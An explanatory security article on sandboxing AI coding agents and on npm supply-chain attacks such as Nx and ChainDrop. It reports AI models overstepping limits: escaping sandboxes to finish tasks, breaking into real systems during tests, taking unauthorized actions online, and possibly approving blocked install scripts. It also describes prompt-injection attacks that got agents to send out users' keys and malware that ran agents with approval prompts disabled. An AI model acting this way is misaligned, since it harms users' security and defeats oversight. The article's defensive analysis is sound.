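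Credentials need even more care than documents, because an attacker can use a stolen key from anywhere. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained instructions to read the employee's cloud keys and send them away, and Claude Code did both in 24 of 25 attempts. A VM would not have helped if it had shared the folder containing the keys. Cowork's guest instead gets a temporary token with limited rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

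**Network access** caused a different failure. Cowork's VM allowed connections only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter treated any approved address as safe. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the VM's own session token. A firewall rule can't distinguish uploads to the user's account from uploads to the attacker's, because both go to the same address.

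Some features give the agent access that limits on shared folders don't cover. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* lists Cowork among the agents that can see the user's screen, control the browser and operate the desktop. If Ana's letter is open on her screen, such an agent can see it without access to the file.

The separation can also hinder defenders. Companies often use security software that monitors programs on every computer, but on the host, Cowork's VM looks like one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but admits this is not the same as live monitoring. WSL has an advantage because Microsoft offers a plug-in that lets its own security software monitor activity inside the Linux environment.

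### AI models and the case for hardware isolation

When Microsoft announced its plans for micro-VMs in June 2026, it argued that research shows AI models "are developing capabilities around escaping sandboxes". It wanted a stronger boundary than process isolation with less overhead than a full VM, particularly for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code.

The first part of the argument has good support. In April, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the possible damage too great. XBOW's AI-assisted attack on Chrome and the growing number of flaws that AI models find in Chromium also support this part of the argument.

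Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and both matter for a sandbox. A model that finds an unknown kernel flaw can threaten even a fully updated computer. A model that is only good at exploiting flaws can still attack users who have not installed the update for a flaw the vendor has already disclosed.

Models have also left sandboxes without an attacker's help. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox "helpfully" to complete a task. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web. Developers therefore have to consider what the agent itself might try, as well as what a malicious package might do.

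Whether this favours VMs depends on how the agent escapes. If it exploits the kernel, Microsoft's argument is sound. The Windows kernel gives programs access to a very large number of functions, any of which may contain a flaw, and models can search them faster than people can. With a VM, one such flaw is no longer enough to escape. Models will look for flaws in hypervisors too, and how much harder they will find hypervisors to exploit cannot be inferred from their general improvement at exploiting software. But the attacker would still need to complete an additional step.

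A hypervisor gives much less protection against an agent that bypasses the isolation. The Next Web describes researchers who escaped the sandboxes of three coding agents, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, without breaking the sandboxes themselves. Anthropic similarly reports that hypervisors and other established isolation tools held up across its products, while its custom network filter failed. Its engineers concluded that the layer a team builds itself is the weakest.

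Microsoft's case for micro-VMs is therefore strong but incomplete. A developer who moves an agent into a VM and then writes a new file-sharing service for it replaces a risk in the kernel with a risk in less tested code. Limiting what the guest receives may protect Ana's letter as much as the hypervisor does.

### Developers who need their own tools

Anthropic uses a VM for office workers but not, by default, for programmers. Claude Code runs directly on the user's computer with access to files, the shell and the network, because Anthropic believes coding agents are of limited use without them. On macOS and Linux, it has a process sandbox that lets commands read files but write only in the workspace, and blocks network access by default.

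Anthropic also expects programmers to understand the commands they approve. But Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, so they may not be checking them carefully. The sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which should let users give the remaining ones more attention.

The practical objections to a VM are stronger. If Ana writes Windows software, a Linux guest may not be able to build or test it. Windows Sandbox can run Windows tools, but it starts without hers and deletes any she installs when it closes. Her project may also need to connect to a database on the host, and Anthropic moved its tool servers out of the VM because of that kind of connection. Sharing the tools, the database and the project with the VM brings back many of the risks she wanted to avoid. Copying them takes time, and she may test a different setup from the one she uses.

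Application Guard isolated web browsing, which is easier than isolating a coding agent. A browser can usually discard a web page when the user has finished reading it, but people run a coding agent for the changes it makes. Those changes eventually have to return to the host, where Ana will probably run the resulting program.

A developer does not need the same isolation for every job. For a stranger's project, she could copy the files into a VM, keep her credentials out of it and review the changes before copying them back. The extra minutes matter little if she does this once a week. For a project she works on all day, testing after every small change, a process sandbox is more practical, because a delay at each command might tempt her to turn the isolation off.

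## Package installs and other harm within granted permissions

Whether Ana's agent works in a VM or a process sandbox, it will have to install packages, which are reusable code published by other programmers. JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from npm, a service with an installation program of the same name. Until July 2026, that program ran packages' set-up scripts by default. The author of a malicious package could therefore use every permission the sandbox granted without finding a flaw in the sandbox.

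### The attack on Nx

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, that the attackers exploited a mistake in the project's automated checks on GitHub, where the team keeps its source code. This let them steal the token (a secret key, unrelated to Windows access tokens) that the team used to publish on npm. The malicious versions stayed online for four hours.

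A script in the packages ran as soon as npm had installed them. According to GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, the script searched for GitHub and npm keys, cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys and keys in environment variables. It then used the victim's own GitHub login to create a public repository and put the stolen data there. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by Wiz, a security company that helped victims, suggests that the attackers chose GitHub to avoid needing servers that investigators could trace.

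The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on victims' computers, started any it found with their approval prompts turned off, and told them to list files that might contain secrets. GitGuardian found such tools on a third of the affected computers it examined, and Wiz found them on about half.

Most of these attempts failed. GitGuardian counted 366 computers where the script tried to use an AI tool, and only 95 produced the list. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. One version of the request claimed to be part of an authorized security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. Gemini's default restriction to the workspace stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the agent searched only the Nx package's own folder and found nothing sensitive.

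In Wiz's sample, the attackers got about 20,000 files this way, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The conventional part of the script did far more damage. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in the published data, and about half still worked when it checked. Agents have become much more capable since then, so a similar attack might steal more through them today.

More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, according to Wiz. Two days after the first attack, the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767, but neither company explains the difference.

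npm removed the malicious packages and cancelled the Nx team's keys, and GitHub took down the repositories of stolen data. The stolen keys themselves lasted longer. Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub keys still worked more than a day after the repositories were gone. GitHub then cancelled most of them, but by that time the attackers had already exposed the private repositories.

The Nx team now requires a person to approve every release. It also had to change its Visual Studio Code extension. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically, so some victims may not have requested an update.

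### ChainDrop, a year later

A much larger attack began on 4 August 2026. ChainDrop, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), infected 2,212 versions of 444 npm packages in under four hours (Likhith, 2026, *ChainDrop npm Worm*). When it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the packages that key controlled and republished them. The infected packages normally have about two billion monthly installs in total (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*).

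In GitGuardian's data, Macs made up 85% of the computers infected in the attack on Nx. ChainDrop could also run on Windows. Its first stage downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, in the version that suited the victim's computer.

### One install under three policies

When an agent installs a package with npm, npm and the package's install script inherit the sandbox's token, so Windows gives the script the same access as any other command the agent runs.

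Suppose Ana asks her agent to add a package, and an attacker has put a malicious script in its latest version. Ana keeps a key for her company's cloud service in her profile folder and a password for a test database in the project. The table compares three policies, all of which let commands write only in the workspace.

| Step | Open: read everything, any network connection | Offline: read everything, no network | Narrow: read the workspace and tools, connect only to an approved package server |
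|---|---|---|---|
| Download the package | Works | Fails, unless npm has a saved copy | Works |
| Read the cloud key | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the database password | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send data to the attacker or to GitHub | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Change the project's files | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change Ana's startup files | Refused | Refused | Refused |

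The open policy limits writing but allows all reading and downloading, so almost every build works. The Nx script changed its victims' startup files so that the computer shut down whenever they opened a new terminal, and the limit on writing would have prevented that. But the script could still have stolen the keys, just as a hijacked browser in Protected Mode could steal documents.

The offline policy, which is close to Codex's default, would have kept the stolen keys on the computer. It also blocks most new installs and any tests that need an online service. If Ana approves network access for the install, the script runs under the open policy.

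A harness could avoid this by downloading the packages with their scripts turned off, then disconnecting from the network and running only the scripts the project needs. This wouldn't work for packages whose scripts download more files, but it would let many projects install packages without giving unfamiliar code both Ana's keys and a network connection.

The narrow policy protects the cloud key even if the network filter fails. On computers without Bun, it would also have interfered with ChainDrop's first stage, which downloaded Bun from GitHub. The same rule blocks legitimate packages that fetch components from other sites. Ana would have to add an exception for each package or keep copies of the components on the approved server.

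That server should only provide downloads. npm itself also accepts new packages, so a script with a stolen publishing key could use an approved connection to npm to spread a worm. Adding GitHub to the approved list would be even riskier, because the Nx attackers sent all their stolen data there and ChainDrop used it as a fallback.

### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

All three policies let the package's script change the project, because the agent needs to do so for its work. Suppose the script runs offline and can't send the cloud key anywhere, so it adds a few lines to the project's build script. That evening, Ana builds the program in her own terminal. The sandbox restricts only the commands the agent runs, so Windows starts the build script with Ana's ordinary token and an open network connection, and the added lines read the key and send it.

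Settings files make this easier because programs may act on them without the user starting anything. The ChainDrop worm used this method to keep running. According to Microsoft's analysis, it used stolen GitHub keys to add settings for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code to victims' repositories. Likhith found such settings in the repository of keyv, the first infected package. Opening the folder in Visual Studio Code or starting a Claude Code session there ran the malware, even if the victim had not installed a package.

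The .git folder carries a similar risk. It can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before a commit. It also contains settings that determine which helper programs Git uses. Ana's terminal and editor both run Git with her rights, so a malicious change to the hooks or settings could take effect within minutes.

npm had a related weakness. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a package from a Git repository could include a settings file that replaced the Git program npm used. This worked even if the user had turned install scripts off.

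Codex makes .git and its own settings folders read-only for this reason, but not .claude or .vscode, where ChainDrop put its files. A project often contains settings for several programs, and an agent's developers may not know which ones Ana uses. Making more folders read-only also blocks more of the work people ask agents to do, such as changing editor settings.

Protecting folders on Ana's computer would not have kept out all of ChainDrop's files, because the worm added them to repositories on GitHub. She would have received them the next time she updated her copy of an infected project. The editor or agent that reads the settings has to guard against these files, for example by asking before it runs a command from a project it has not opened before.

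The agent needs to edit the source code, so a sandbox can't make it read-only. Ana can review the changes before she runs them, but a large package may contain more code than she could read in a week. She can also use Codex's separate sandbox command to sandbox the builds and tests she starts herself. Someone eventually has to run the finished program with ordinary rights, so sandboxing them first delays the risk and gives her more time to notice a problem.

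### Instructions that use the agent's access

The Nx attackers used AI tools in a way that resembled prompt injection, except that their malicious code was already running when it gave instructions to an agent. In both cases, the attacker uses access that the user granted for another purpose.

Suppose a README contains an instruction to attach the project's settings to a bug report and send the report to an outside address. If Ana's agent follows the instruction by running a command, each of the three policies has the same effect as it had on the package's script. For example, the offline policy blocks the message, and the open policy lets it through.

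But the agent may have other ways to send the data, such as a mail tool that runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also try another method when one fails, while a package's script can do only what its author planned for.

Unlike a script, an agent can refuse an instruction. Refusals during the Nx attack probably protected some victims, but Wiz warns that such safeguards are inconsistent. In Anthropic's exercise with a deceptive prompt, Claude Code hardly ever refused. Refusals may reduce the number of successful attacks, but Ana has to look at the agent's permissions to work out what an attacker could reach.

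### Test agents that reached real systems

Agents can also use access that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations' real systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be attacking practice targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

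According to Anthropic, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. The testers had meant to deny that access, so by this report's definition the models escaped, even though they did not have to break through a network restriction. Anthropic has asked the research organization METR to investigate independently.

A separate incident that summer was more like the package attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. In both incidents, Anthropic had intentionally left out the cybersecurity safeguards it includes in released models, so the models might have behaved differently in ordinary use.

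Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block that access. Before the agent starts, the harness can try to connect to an outside address and abort the run if the connection succeeds. This check takes a second or two and would catch the simplest cases of access left open by mistake.

### Keys with fewer rights

A scoped credential is a key that works only for certain actions, for certain resources or for a limited time. In the Nx attack, a GitHub key that could only read one project would not have let the attackers make all of a victim's private repositories public, and a key that expired after an hour would have been useless to them two days later.

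The Nx team replaced its stored publishing key with trusted publishing, in which the project's release process on GitHub identifies itself to npm each time it publishes. This leaves no long-lasting key for an attacker to steal.

ChainDrop showed the limits of trusted publishing. Its attackers took over a developer's GitHub account and used the projects' own release processes to publish the first 11 packages. The packages had valid provenance, a signed record of the source code and process that produced them. The record was accurate, but it did not cover whether the person who changed the source code had the right to do so. According to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ChainDrop could also steal short-lived keys from the memory of GitHub's build machines.

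In separate research, GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in settings files for Model Context Protocol tools. If a command can read such a file, so can every package it installs. Moving a key from the file into a helper program is not always enough, because ChainDrop also tried to get the user's key from GitHub's command-line program. It is safer to give the agent's account its own key, with access to only one project, and no login to Ana's account.

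After a theft, the user has to cancel the stolen keys, but the ChainDrop worm could install a program that watched a stolen GitHub key and took destructive action if the victim cancelled it. Likhith therefore advises victims to remove that program before cancelling the key.

### Package lists and waiting periods

After ChainDrop, Wiz recommended dependency allowlists, which list the packages a project may install. A list of names alone would probably not have helped much. Many companies would have approved keyv, which had more than 150 million downloads a week, and its infected version had the right name and valid provenance. A list of exact versions is much stronger, because it blocks updates until someone adds them to the list.

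A waiting period is easier to maintain. The malicious Nx packages were online for only four hours. By the evening of 4 August, the maintainers or npm had replaced the first 11 ChainDrop packages with safe versions, although a few of the others were still available. A rule that rejected anything less than three days old would have kept out nearly all of them. The rule works because security companies scan new packages within minutes, so it doesn't depend on other users installing the packages first and being harmed.

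Several tools now have such a rule. According to the technology blogger Robert, the installer pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, while npm offers a delay but leaves it off. GitHub explains in a review of its defences that Dependabot, its service for proposing updates, waits three days but proposes security fixes immediately. Without that exception, the delay would leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

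npm also changed how it treats install scripts. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that from version 12, released in July, npm runs a package's install scripts only if the project has approved them. ChainDrop infected hundreds of packages a month later and still relied mainly on install scripts, which suggests that many computers had not yet switched to the new version.

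A week after npm 12 came out, someone published malicious versions of the AsyncAPI packages, which programmers use to describe how their services exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that the code ran when a program loaded the package, not during installation, so turning off install scripts did not stop it. An agent that installed one of these packages and then ran the project's tests would probably have started the malicious code within a minute. The sandbox therefore has to cover the tests as well as the install.

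npm stores the list of approved scripts in package.json, a project file that agents often need to edit. If an install fails because npm has blocked a script, the agent might approve the script to finish its task. The harness should show Ana any change to that list, or keep the real list outside the workspace.

### Approvals and logs

Wiesen calls approving nearly every command "inefficient and pesky", and even careful approval would have helped little against ChainDrop. On the morning of 4 August, Ana would have had no reason to refuse a prompt to install keyv, a well-known package, and her approval could not confirm that the new version was safe.

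Approvals work better for rare actions that the person can judge. A developer knows whether she meant to publish a new version today. npm now offers staged publishing, which makes a new version public only after someone approves it with a second form of identification. Starting around January 2027, GitHub plans to block direct publishing with keys that bypass this identification. This would stop a worm that had only a stolen key, but not an attacker who tricked the developer into approving a release.

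Attackers also have to be unable to turn off approval prompts. The Nx script could start AI tools without prompts because the tools let whoever started them turn the prompts off. The workspace restriction was still on, and it stopped some of the Gemini runs. An employer could keep scripts from turning off the prompts by locking the approval settings in a place that ordinary programs cannot change.

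Logs can show which keys an attacker might have, though they do not prevent theft. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations after the Nx attack, and most said its message was the first sign they had received. Much of the evidence was in employees' personal GitHub accounts, which the companies' own logs did not cover. Anthropic found its test incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 past runs, a review it began only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem.

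GitHub is testing a tool that records every outgoing connection from its build machines, and it plans to add blocking later. A harness could keep a similar record for each of Ana's installs, listing the package versions, the files the scripts opened and the addresses they contacted. She would need to store it where the agent's account can't write, or a malicious package could delete the entries about itself.
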